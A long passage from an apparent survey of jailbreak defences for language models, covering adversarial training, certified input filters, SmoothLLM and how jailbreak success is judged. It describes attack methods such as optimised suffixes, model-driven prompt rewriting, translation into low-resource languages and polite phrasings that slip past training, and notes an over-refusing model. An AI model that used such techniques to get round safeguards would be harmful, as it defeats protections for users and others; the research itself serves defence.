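These annotators write new examples rather than making small edits to labelled text, and people label each one, so nobody has to assume that an old label still applies. This costs far more than running TextFooler. Of the five families, this one is the closest to jailbreak testing, where the attacker can write anything and somebody has to judge the result.

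### What replaces the label in a generative model

Suppose a developer wants the tenant's chatbot to refuse to help forge the landlord's signature, however the tenant asks. Many refusals would be acceptable, but the developer can choose one. The developer can also choose a text to avoid, such as an opening line that agrees to help.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the resulting loss as

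−log f_θ(y | x + δ) + log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ)

Here x is a harmful request, y is the target refusal and ŷ is the text to avoid. The term f_θ(y | x + δ) is the probability that the model writes y in reply to the attacked request. Minimising the loss makes the refusal more likely and the forbidden text less likely. In the experiments, y was always "Sorry, I can't do that."

The attacker's goal also shifts from finding any change that raises the loss on the correct label, as in the classifier formula, to finding the δ that makes one particular text, ŷ, as likely as possible.

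A model could keep this loss low by refusing everything, so developers usually add a term that rewards normal replies to a set of ordinary conversations.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a version called CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations because it states a preference between the two texts. It measures how far training has shifted the model towards the refusal, compared with a frozen copy of the original model, θ₀:

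h = log [ f_θ(y | x + δ) / f_θ₀(y | x) ] − log [ f_θ(ŷ | x + δ) / f_θ₀(ŷ | x) ]

Training then minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where the developer chooses β. With β at 0.2, the target for h is 2.5. Suppose the original model, without an attack, gives the refusal a 10% probability and the forbidden text 20%. Before training, an attack changes these to 5% and 40%, so h is about −1.4 and the penalty is about 15. After training, the probabilities under attack are 40% and 5%, so h is about 2.8 and the penalty is below 0.1. Pushing h much higher would increase the penalty again, which helps prevent the model from learning to refuse everything.

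### Training on discrete attacks

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test of jailbreak attacks and R2D2, the first adversarial training method to make chat models substantially more resistant to a range of attacks. R2D2 trains a model against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack that appends a string of tokens to a request and repeatedly alters the string to make a chosen reply more likely.

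One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor (GPU), so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 partly finished attacks. At each training step it picks eight, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours. Building eight attacks from scratch at every step would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

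R2D2's loss also combines a fixed refusal, a text to avoid and ordinary conversations. Its term for the text to avoid, −log(1 − f_θ(ŷ | x + δ)), flattens out near zero once that text becomes unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues' version of this term has no lower bound, so they added cut-offs. They had tried R2D2's version in their own method but couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful.

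### Training on continuous attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues' main method, CAT, replaces GCG's search through tokens with small changes to the prompt's embeddings. Each attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes, compared with about 2,570 passes for R2D2. They calculate a 299-fold reduction over a whole training run, but this assumes 2,000 steps of R2D2, whereas Mazeika and colleagues report 500. The reduction per attack, about 128-fold, is the safer figure.

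*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) introduced the embedding attack, with no limit on how much it could change the embeddings. The attack got Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat to begin complying with every harmful request in the test, after an average of fewer than nine passes. Anyone who downloads an open model can alter its embeddings directly, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow's reason for not calling their method a defence no longer holds for such models.

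CAT and CAPO limit the size of their perturbations, typically to 5–10% of the average size of an embedding. To check that the perturbations were what made models more robust, Xhonneux and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma, with the same preference loss but no perturbations. It became no more robust.

A related method, latent adversarial training, perturbs the hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes between its embeddings and its output. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, the version Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024 doesn't aim at a particular harmful text. In some cases, this version made a model more likely to stop responding to hidden triggers planted in its training data.

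### Attacks the model has not seen

Goyal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes a model highly robust to one kind of attack but leaves it vulnerable to kinds it has not seen. Kumar and Mishra (2025) similarly warn in *Robustness in Large Language Models* that many remedies address a specific vulnerability and are hard to generalise.

R2D2 is a good test of whether adversarial training generalises across attacks, because Mazeika and colleagues trained it on one attack and tested it on many. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. Zephyr 7B is a chat model built from the same base model as R2D2 but without its adversarial training, and Llama 2 7B Chat had Meta's own safety training.

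| Attack | Method | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain harmful request | 65.8 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| GCG | Appends an optimised string | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses prompts written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the prompt | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | A language model explores several rewrites | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |
| TAP (transfer) | Reuses TAP prompts made for another model | 69.3 | 54.3 | 7.8 |

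GCG, the attack used in training, almost stops working. It succeeds less often than making the request without an attack, which suggests that the model partly learned to refuse prompts because they contain an odd string of tokens.

R2D2 never trained on human-written jailbreaks, and their success rate fell from 66.0% to 13.6%. But the success rate of plain requests fell by almost the same amount, and the jailbreaks worked no better than plain requests on either model. The drop is therefore weak evidence against the survey's verdict, since it mostly reflects R2D2 teaching a rather compliant model to refuse.

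The results for PAIR and TAP support the verdict much more clearly. On Zephyr these attacks were hardly needed, because plain requests already worked. On the R2D2 model, TAP raised the success rate from 14.2% to 60.8%. The gap was wider for requests that need no accompanying document and don't ask for copyrighted text, where plain requests succeeded 1% of the time, GCG never succeeded, and TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. TAP's ability to adapt to its target can't fully explain this, since prompts made for another model also worked more than half the time.

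A likelier reason is that R2D2 made particular replies improbable after a particular style of prompt. GCG depends on getting one of those replies, but a rewritten request can lead to harmful text that starts quite differently. Llama 2 was much more vulnerable than R2D2 to GCG and much less vulnerable to rewriting, so a ranking based on GCG alone would have put the two models in the wrong order for anyone worried about PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several different attacks.

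Xhonneux and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their models never saw GCG in training, yet all of them became more resistant to it on average across the tested attacks, and the loss under embedding attacks closely tracked the loss under GCG in several versions of Gemma. PAIR succeeded against 10% of requests on a CAT-trained Zephyr, compared with 40% on the R2D2 model. On two other models trained with CAT, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B, PAIR still had a high success rate. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attack in the main test. (AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.)

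So robustness can extend to unseen attacks, but unevenly, and these tests used only 40 requests per attack. The gap between 10% and 40% is too large to put down to chance, but zero successes out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 9%. The training and test requests also came from the same collection, and Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that such overlap makes adversarially trained models look more robust than they are. All of these models had 7 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

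Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed a much simpler gap while chatting with the R2D2 model and their own. The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story", a case of over-refusal, but answered when the request began with "Could you please". The same polite opening also got harmful requests past its training.

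## Detecting, correcting and certifying inputs

Adversarial training changes the model, but developers can also leave the model unchanged and process the text before the model reads it. Goyal and colleagues list two families of defence besides adversarial training: methods that detect and correct altered text, and methods that prove a limit on what an attacker can do. Researchers developed both mainly for classifiers, and applying them to chatbots usually requires adding a classifier.

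### Repairing the text first

The simplest repair is to run a spell-checker on the input before it reaches the classifier, so that "wodnerful" becomes "wonderful" again. One system in the survey uses a small neural network to predict the intended word. When it fails to recognise a word, it can pass the word through unchanged, replace it with a neutral word, or use a second network trained on a larger, more general body of text. Using a neutral word is risky because removing "wonderful" from a film review may be what the attacker wanted.

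In synonym encoding, a defence against word swaps, the developer groups words that lie close together in the embedding space and gives each group a single code. If "wonderful", "marvellous" and "tremendous" share a code, swapping one for another leaves the classifier's input unchanged. This works only if the attacker's substitutes fall in the same group as the words they replace. Wider groups cover more swaps but also merge words that a reader would distinguish.

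A third method, Randomized Substitution and Vote, makes many copies of a text, replaces random words in each with synonyms, and takes the label the model gives most often. If that label differs from the model's label for the submitted text, the method treats the text as an attack. Random changes tend to break an attack because the attacker has usually searched for one particular combination of words.

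Goyal and colleagues note that most of this work covers misspellings and synonyms, mostly in text classification. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin, in *Adversarial Natural Language Processing* (2025), warn that detection and filtering may do little against sophisticated, changing attacks. A spell-checker might help the tenant's chatbot with a badly typed question about the lease, but it does not stop a correctly spelled request for help with forgery.

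### What a certificate proves

A certificate is a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit alters a model's decision. Unlike an ordinary robustness test, it also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the limit.

The certified radius of an input is the largest edit for which the proof holds, such as changing any two words. The true safe distance may be larger, but calculating it exactly for a neural network is intractable in general. Certified accuracy at a chosen radius is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large.

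The classifier that got 620 of 1,000 film reviews right under attack has a measured robust accuracy of 62%. Suppose the attacker could change at most two words per review, and a proof shows that no such change can alter the classifier's correct decision on 540 of the reviews. Certified accuracy is then 54%, and accuracy under the worst possible two-word attack lies between the two figures. Proving that a decision stays the same requires no label, but calculating certified accuracy does, because a decision can stay the same and still be wrong.

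Interval bound propagation, one of the main techniques, starts with a list of permitted substitutes for each word. For every number in the word's embedding, it records the lowest and highest values among those substitutes. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating the lowest and highest values each unit could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for any other label, no permitted combination of substitutes can change the answer. Developers can also train the network to make these bounds tighter.

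The bounds are often much too wide because the method does not track how values depend on one another. Suppose two units copy the same number between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The answer is always 0, but the method uses only the separate range of each copy, so it returns a range of −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate over many layers.

### Certifying by random masking

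*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK, which needs no list of synonyms and treats the network as a black box. It hides a random selection of words, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and takes a vote. The developer first trains the classifier on masked texts so that it can classify text with missing words.

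In their example, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". RanMASK keeps three of the five words in each copy:

| Masked copy | Label |
|---|---|
| I ___ like ___ movie | Positive |
| I truly ___ this ___ | Negative |
| ___ truly like ___ movie | Positive |
| I ___ ___ this movie | Neutral |
| ___ truly like this ___ | Positive |

"Positive" wins with three votes out of five. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose a label and another 5,000 to certify it.

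The proof compares copies of the original and the attacked text that hide the same positions. When the mask hides every altered word, the two copies are identical and get the same label. An attacker can therefore change only the votes from copies in which at least one altered word is visible. For a text x of h words, with k left visible and at most d altered to produce x′,

p(x) − p(x′) ≤ βΔ, where Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

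- p is the share of all possible masked copies that get the winning label.
- C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from h, so Δ is the probability that at least one altered word is visible.
- β is the share of those exposed copies that voted for the winning label before the attack. The attacker can't take away votes that the label never had.

If p(x) − βΔ is above one half, the predicted label stays the same after the attack. Because p(x) is estimated from a sample, RanMASK uses a conservative lower estimate, and the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

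The five-word sentence is too short to certify against two changes, since only one of the ten possible masks hides both altered words. A 40-word news item with four words visible has a certified radius of four words if at least 90% of its copies get the right label. Δ is 0.355 with four altered words and 0.427 with five. With β set to 1, the safest value, subtracting Δ from 0.9 gives 0.545 for four words, which passes, and 0.473 for five, which fails.

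Zeng and colleagues use p for β instead of 1, because they estimated β by altering random positions and found it close to p. With β at 0.9, the five-word case gives 0.516 and passes. But an attacker doesn't choose positions at random. The model probably labels copies that show the most informative words correctly more often than average, so the true β for an attack that targets those words may be higher than the estimate. The published radii are therefore partly estimates.

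On AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, masking 40% of the words gave 96.2% accuracy and certified at least half the texts against one changed word. Masking 90% extended the certificate to five changed words but lowered accuracy to 91.1%. On film-review sentences, the best certificate covered two changed words, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3%. At 90% masking, the film classifier did no better than chance because the few words that express the sentiment were nearly always hidden.

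The proof puts no condition on what the new words mean, so in a film review, a one-word certificate for "The acting is wonderful" would also cover "The acting is dreadful". A large certified radius therefore isn't obviously desirable for sentiment analysis.

RanMASK also did well against actual attacks, but some of that success is misleading. Under TextFooler, the synonym attack described earlier, its accuracy on AG News was 55.1%, compared with 15.8% for an undefended model. Accuracy fell to 42.7% when Zeng and colleagues averaged the classifier's scores instead of counting votes. They acknowledge that voting can fool attacks that search by following small changes in the score. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a random-masking model became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew, and concludes that its robustness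 came largely from confusing the attack. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), an attack called MAYA cut RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8%. This result is consistent with RanMASK's certificates, which cover only a few changed words per text, but there may be little protection beyond them.

### The limits the survey admits

Goyal and colleagues describe certification methods as limited to small networks and a few tasks, with bounds that lose precision. They also found very few defences of any kind that had been tested on text generation.

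The complaint about size is fair for interval bounds but too broad for voting methods. *SAFER* (2020) had already certified BERT against word substitutions using only queries to the model, and Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa. *RobustMask* (2025) has since extended random masking to models that rank search results. These models are still much smaller than current chatbots, and they all choose from a limited set of answers.

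That matters because a vote needs answers that repeat. A chatbot given 1,000 masked copies of the tenant's question may write 1,000 different replies, each with one vote. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes the same difficulty at the level of single tokens. If a reply originally began with "You", a certificate of stability would count any other opening word as a failure, even a harmless one. Changing one token also shifts the probabilities of all later tokens.

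The usual way out is to certify a yes-or-no decision about the text, such as "this request is harmful".

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, certify the decision of a filter that reads prompts. Their method, erase-and-check, targets attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. In the simplest version, the attacker adds them at the end:

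1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. If the filter flags any of these versions, reject the prompt.

Suppose the tenant asks for help forging a signature and appends six tokens of gibberish that get the request past the filter. After six erasures, the filter checks the original request alone. If it would have flagged that request without the suffix, it flags it now, whatever the six tokens were. The same holds for every suffix of up to d tokens.

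The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful requests, so it can be calculated without running an attack. Llama 2, used as the filter, detected 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the job, detected all 120 requests it was tested on. Its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%, and the 400 harmful requests used to train and validate it came from the same collection as the 120 test requests.

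The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 100-token prompt and up to 20 added tokens, the number of versions to check is:

| Where the added tokens may go | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

For adversarial tokens scattered through the prompt, Kumar and colleagues went up to six tokens. Their prompts averaged about 14 tokens, and each took 28 seconds to process.

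More checks also cause more false alarms, because a single flag rejects the prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would reject about 2% of such prompts and 1,811 checks would reject 84%. Real checks overlap heavily, so the rise is slower. The DistilBERT version accepted about 98% of harmless prompts even with blocks of 30 tokens. But ChatGPT wrote those prompts, which included requests to describe Halloween traditions and the life of Marie Curie. They are a poor test of over-refusal, which mostly affects harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

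Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if even one erased version is flagged, because a majority vote would certify much less. Kumar and colleagues prove that a vote over the same versions can't cover a suffix longer than d/2, because the attacker's tokens remain in too many of them. They can do without the majority vote because they assume that nobody wants a harmless request to look harmful. That assumption is reasonable for a jailbreak but less so for a document from a third party, since a landlord, for example, might want the chatbot to refuse to read the lease.

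The larger gap is that the guarantee covers only additions to a request the filter already recognises, not rewordings of it. If the tenant rephrases the request from scratch, erasing tokens will not recover the original. The guarantee therefore does not cover PAIR and TAP, the rewriting attacks that defeated the R2D2 model.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) takes a majority vote on replies instead of prompts. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a few per cent of the characters in each, and collects the chatbot's replies. A judge marks each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the replies in the majority. The method involves no retraining, although Shaw and colleagues' survey describes it as a form of adversarial training.

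Voting across several altered copies of an input can make a defence more reliable than using one copy. If each copy has a 60% chance of defeating the attack, a vote across ten copies has an 83% chance, counting a tie as safe. At 80% per copy, the chance is over 99%.

In the experiments, the success rate of GCG, the attack that appends an optimised string, fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, which typos disrupt much less, and its success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 only halved. Using ten copies also requires ten times as many queries, and the typos interfere with ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

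The guarantee assumes what Robey and colleagues call k-instability: an attack always fails if k or more characters of its suffix change, and works otherwise. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* and found that success rates decline gradually as more characters change and don't reach zero. They replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε" and estimate ε from measured attacks. Six random character swaps brought GCG's fitted success rate on Llama 2 below 5%.

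In one example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character attack suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of the prompt. At least six of those changes fall in the suffix about 98% of the time. If that many changes have a 95% chance of defeating the attack, each copy has at least a 93% chance of defeating it, and a vote over ten copies succeeds more than 99.99% of the time.

That last figure is doubtful because the calculation needs ε to hold for each suffix separately, while the measured curve is an average over many suffixes. Suppose 4% of suffixes survive almost any alteration and the rest always fail. The average success rate would be about 4%, apparently within the 5% limit, but the vote would nearly always fail against the durable suffixes. An attacker who found one could keep using it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence,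 and say that their fitted curves may not apply to other attacks or models.

### Certificates for the output

Three papers from 2026 have "provable", "certification" or "sound" in their titles, and they prove quite different things.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses reasoning similar to RanMASK's to give a certified radius for a classifier that votes over randomly altered prompts. The guarantee is that the classifier's decision stays the same within that radius, which doesn't directly limit what a chatbot may write.

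*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* certifies that an attacker who tampers with a limited amount of training data can't push generated text into a predefined set of harmful texts. This suits free text much better than requiring the output to stay the same. But the certificate doesn't cover jailbreak prompts, because they don't alter the training data, and someone has to define the harmful set.

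Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a given prompt. Sampling can provide an upper bound. If 1,000 random replies include no harmful ones, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Their main contribution is a lower bound. The algorithm searches the tree of possible replies, starting with the branches most likely to lead to harm, and can prove that the probability of harm is at least a certain amount, even when it is too small for ordinary sampling to detect. A tester can use the lower bound to show that a prompt is dangerous, but not that it is safe. The results apply only to the prompt tested, so a low figure for the tenant's plain request doesn't mean the figure would be low for a reworded one.

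None of the three proves that a chatbot's replies stay harmless for every prompt an attacker might write. Rando and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a principled defence that does so while "harmful" has no formal definition and there is no natural limit on what an attacker can do.

### Filters, and who marks the exam

Developers often use classifiers to check both the chatbot's input and its output. An input filter checks the request and can block it before the model writes anything. An output filter checks the reply, so it can catch harmful text that came from an innocent-looking prompt.

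A filter without a certificate can be fragile. When Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack their DistilBERT filter directly, 12 added tokens reduced its detection rate from 100% to zero. Checking a random 30% of the erased versions brought detection back above 90% for suffixes of up to 20 tokens. This takes a fraction of the computation needed to check every version, but it provides no guarantee.

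Output filters create a different problem for testers, who usually count successful attacks by having another language model judge the replies. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence built around a filter similar to the judge can score almost perfectly without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

Suppose 1,000 attacks on the tenant's chatbot produce 200 replies with usable help for forgers, and the judge flags 180 of them and misses 20. If the developer installs that same judge as the output filter, it blocks the 180, and the tester reports an attack success rate of 0% when the real rate is 2%. Now suppose a different filter blocks 190 of the 200, including all 20 that the judge misses. The judge flags the remaining ten, so the tester reports the real rate of 1%, which makes this filter look worse than the first even though it blocks more of the harmful replies.

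SmoothLLM's guarantee is circular in this way because Robey and colleagues' formula uses the same function to classify replies for the vote and to determine whether the defence succeeded. If the function misses a certain kind of harmful reply, those replies count as safe in the vote and as successes in the guarantee. It can also mislabel harmless replies as jailbreaks. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often led the model to reply that the prompt contained unrelated words and symbols, and that several common judges classify such replies as jailbreaks.

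Testers can reduce the problem by having people score the defence, or by using a judge built differently from the filter. Such a judge may still miss some of what the filter misses, so testers need to check the judge and the filter against the same human-rated replies.

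## What counts as a failure when there is no right answer

People can check a judge against their own ratings only if they agree on what they are rating. This was easy with the film reviews, because a failure was any answer that differed from the recorded label. For a chatbot, testers first have to decide which replies count as failures, and published tests differ widely on this.

### The survey's metrics

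Goyal and colleagues list 17 metrics for evaluating defences, and 11 of them need a right answer to compare the output with. These include accuracy, the error rate, attack success rate, certified accuracy and the F1 score. The other six don't measure the quality of the output. One measures how similar the attacked texts are to the originals, another measures how natural people find them, and a third counts the attacker's queries. The remaining three measure how stable a classifier's decision is when the input changes, whether or not the decision was correct.

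The only metric on the list designed for generated text is BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, such as a human translation:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, the weights w are usually a quarter each, and BP lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference.

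Suppose the reference answer to the tenant's question about moving out early is "You could sublet the flat for the remaining five months." The reply "You could not sublet the flat for the remaining five months" gives the opposite advice but scores 0.74 out of 1. "Ask your landlord whether someone else can take over the lease" is sensible advice but scores 0, because the only word it shares with the reference is "the". Adding more reference answers would help a little, but nobody can list every good reply.

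Goyal and colleagues call for better metrics, because most evaluations of robustness reuse measures of ordinary performance. They also want more defences tested on generation tasks such as summarisation. Both requests are reasonable, but a better metric won't help evaluate the tenant's chatbot until somebody decides which replies count as failures.

### The criterion and the judge

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the success criterion from the judge, two things that jailbreak studies often conflate. The success criterion defines which replies really count as failures. The judge applies that definition in practice, and can be, for example, a person, a word search or another language model. Both take a request and a reply and return 1 or 0, but testers see only the judge's scores.

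In the forgery example, the criterion for failure might be that a reply would help somebody forge a signature that a letting agent would accept. The judge might be a program that searches replies for "I can't help with that". The program could misclassify many replies, and testers can identify those errors only by checking its results against the criterion.

A test can also go wrong when the judge makes no mistakes, if the definition of failure is a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine defining a failure as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus". A word search would apply this definition without error, but the results would not measure safety.

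Jailbreak studies often choose a judge without clearly defining what it should detect. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore warn against taking judges' published accuracy figures at face value. The problem is worst for categories such as hate speech and stereotyping, where careful people disagree about the criterion.

### Three awkward replies

Suppose the tenant asks for help forging the landlord's signature, and the chatbot gives one of these replies:

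- An empty agreement. The chatbot says it would be delighted to help, repeats the request and stops.
- A confident but false answer. It describes a detailed method that would fool nobody.
- A partial answer with warnings. It says that forgery is a crime, then gives some of the help requested.

Whether the attack succeeded depends on the definition:

| Reply | No refusal phrase | Any compliance | StrongREJECT score (0 to 1) | Real usefulness |
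|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty agreement | Success | Success | 0 | Failure |
| Confident but false | Success | Success | Up to 1 | Failure |
| Partial, with warnings | Depends on the wording | Success | In between | Depends on what is missing |

Early jailbreak studies mostly used the definition in the first column. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counted the attack as successful if it found none. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how inaccurate this method can be. They tried eight attacks on three small open models, with the same 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back into English. The phrase search counted this attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, while a language model that scored how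 specific and convincing the replies were counted it as successful in 2.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues then read 50 of the replies from one model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, probably because it treated the request as a translation task. These 31 replies were neither refusals nor helpful answers.

Searching for refusal phrases can also miss real failures. If a chatbot writes "I'm sorry you're having trouble with your landlord" and then explains how to forge the signature, the search may count the response as a refusal because it contains "I'm sorry".

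Some studies have reused classifiers that detect toxic language, but these don't measure whether a reply gives a harmful answer. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a reply can be abusive without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be polite.

The broadest definition counts an attack as a success whenever the chatbot goes along with the request. This deals with the translated requests, and it suits a developer who wants to know whether the model follows its rules. If the rule is to refuse all help with forgery, the chatbot breaks it even when its advice is useless. But the definition counts the empty agreement the same as a working set of instructions, so it is a poor measure of how much an attacker gains.

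### A graded rubric

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a rubric to separate these cases. A language model reads the request and the reply, decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With r equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two ratings written as s and c, the score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

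A refusal scores 0, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. A partial answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for being convincing scores 5/8, or about 0.63. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success, so the two ratings had to add up to at least 7.

The StrongREJECT rubric handles replies that agree to help but provide nothing useful well. Under its judge prompt, reproduced in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a reply with no specific helpful information counts as a refusal. In one of Souly and colleagues' examples, a model responds to a forbidden request with manic laughter, promises to help, and then prints only fragments of the question. Two existing graders scored this reply as 100% jailbroken, while StrongREJECT gave it zero.

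To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rubric's scores averaged 0.01 higher than the human ratings, while scores from a search for refusal phrases averaged 0.48 higher. The phrase search also tended to rank the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the wrong order. Its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the rubric.

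A confident but false answer is harder to classify. The judge uses a rubric to rate whether a reply is convincing, not whether it is correct, and is prompted to choose the higher rating when in doubt. A detailed method that would fool nobody can therefore get full marks. The human ratings don't show whether such a method works either, because the raters scored how thoroughly a model had been jailbroken and nobody tried out the advice.

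Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It put the translation attack's success rate at 62.7%, compared with 2.7% from the model applying StrongREJECT's rubric. For an attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier's rate was 0% and the rubric's was 37.3%, so neither judge is consistently stricter. Without replies that people have labelled independently, nobody can tell whether one judge is wrong or the two use different definitions of success.

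### Real usefulness

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. To count as a successful jailbreak, a reply must be relevant to the harmful aim, factually correct and complete enough to act on, and any steps that depend on one another must be in the right order. The paper presents this definition as an addition to refusal tests, since a chatbot may be required to refuse a request even if its answer would have been poor.

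Judging the advice is difficult because somebody has to know whether it works. Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise struggle to tell whether instructions for building a bomb would work, and a language model acting as judge may know no more than a non-expert.

A reply's usefulness also depends on what the attacker could have found without the model. Souly and colleagues chose their 313 test requests so that a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. This makes the replies easier to grade and safe to publish, but even a reply with a perfect score may only give an attacker what they could have found in an hour of searching.

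### Requests that were never forbidden

A sound definition of failure doesn't help if the test requests are badly chosen. A large comparison of jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues used 160 requests based on the usage policies of five major companies. When the requests were sent without a jailbreak, the reported success rate ranged from 31% on Llama 2 to 52% on Vicuna, and it reached 80–94% in categories such as adult content. Either the models often complied with prohibited requests when asked directly, or many of the requests weren't prohibited.

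Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found the second explanation much more plausible. The adult content category, for example, includes a request for tips on using dating apps. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force during the study. Answering one of them would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

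In many of the borderline requests, the user asks whether the chatbot can do something, such as help build an AI system for lobbying, but doesn't ask it to do so. Other requests don't name a candidate or cause. When asked for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents, Llama 3 wrote a template so generic that it can hardly be called persuasive. Llama 3 refused the only clearly forbidden request.

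Chu and colleagues reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category, even though only one request in ten could produce a clear violation. The seven borderline verdicts depend heavily on the policy's exact wording. It banned "facilitating" political campaigning, and reasonable people could disagree about whether vague advice does that.

Other collections have similar faults. Souly and colleagues found one request about using marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and another for classified information about nuclear weapons. A model that has never seen the classified information can only refuse or make something up. For their own collection, they kept only requests that the major providers all prohibit and that the latest models refused. This removes most of the doubtful cases, but it leaves out forbidden requests that models already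 answer without an attack, which are failures too.

### Is success ill defined?

Rando and colleagues think the trouble goes deeper than careless test design. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An attack on a classifier succeeds if a small change to the input produces a wrong label, and anyone can check both conditions.
2. A chatbot has no single task. Its developer wants it to be helpful, honest and harmless, and there is no formal definition of any of these.
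3. Whether a reply is harmful is therefore partly subjective and depends on the context.
4. Researchers usually leave the decision to another language model, which makes the definition circular: a harmful reply is one that the judge calls harmful.
5. A good defence also has to keep the chatbot useful, and usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks is just as hard to define.
6. Researchers therefore can't reliably tell whether a new attack or defence is an improvement.

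The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true of borderline replies, but not of every reply. For example, complete, correct instructions for forging a signature count as a failure under all four definitions in the table.

The circularity in the fourth premise is common, but researchers can avoid it by writing down the criterion before choosing a judge, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Beyer and colleagues suggest a way to do this without deciding what is harmful. They treat the choice of rules as separate from how hard it is to make a model break them, so a tester can take the developer's rules as given. This works well for one chatbot, but two chatbots with different rules are harder to compare. For such comparisons, Beyer and colleagues propose testing only for behaviour that most or all developers prohibit.

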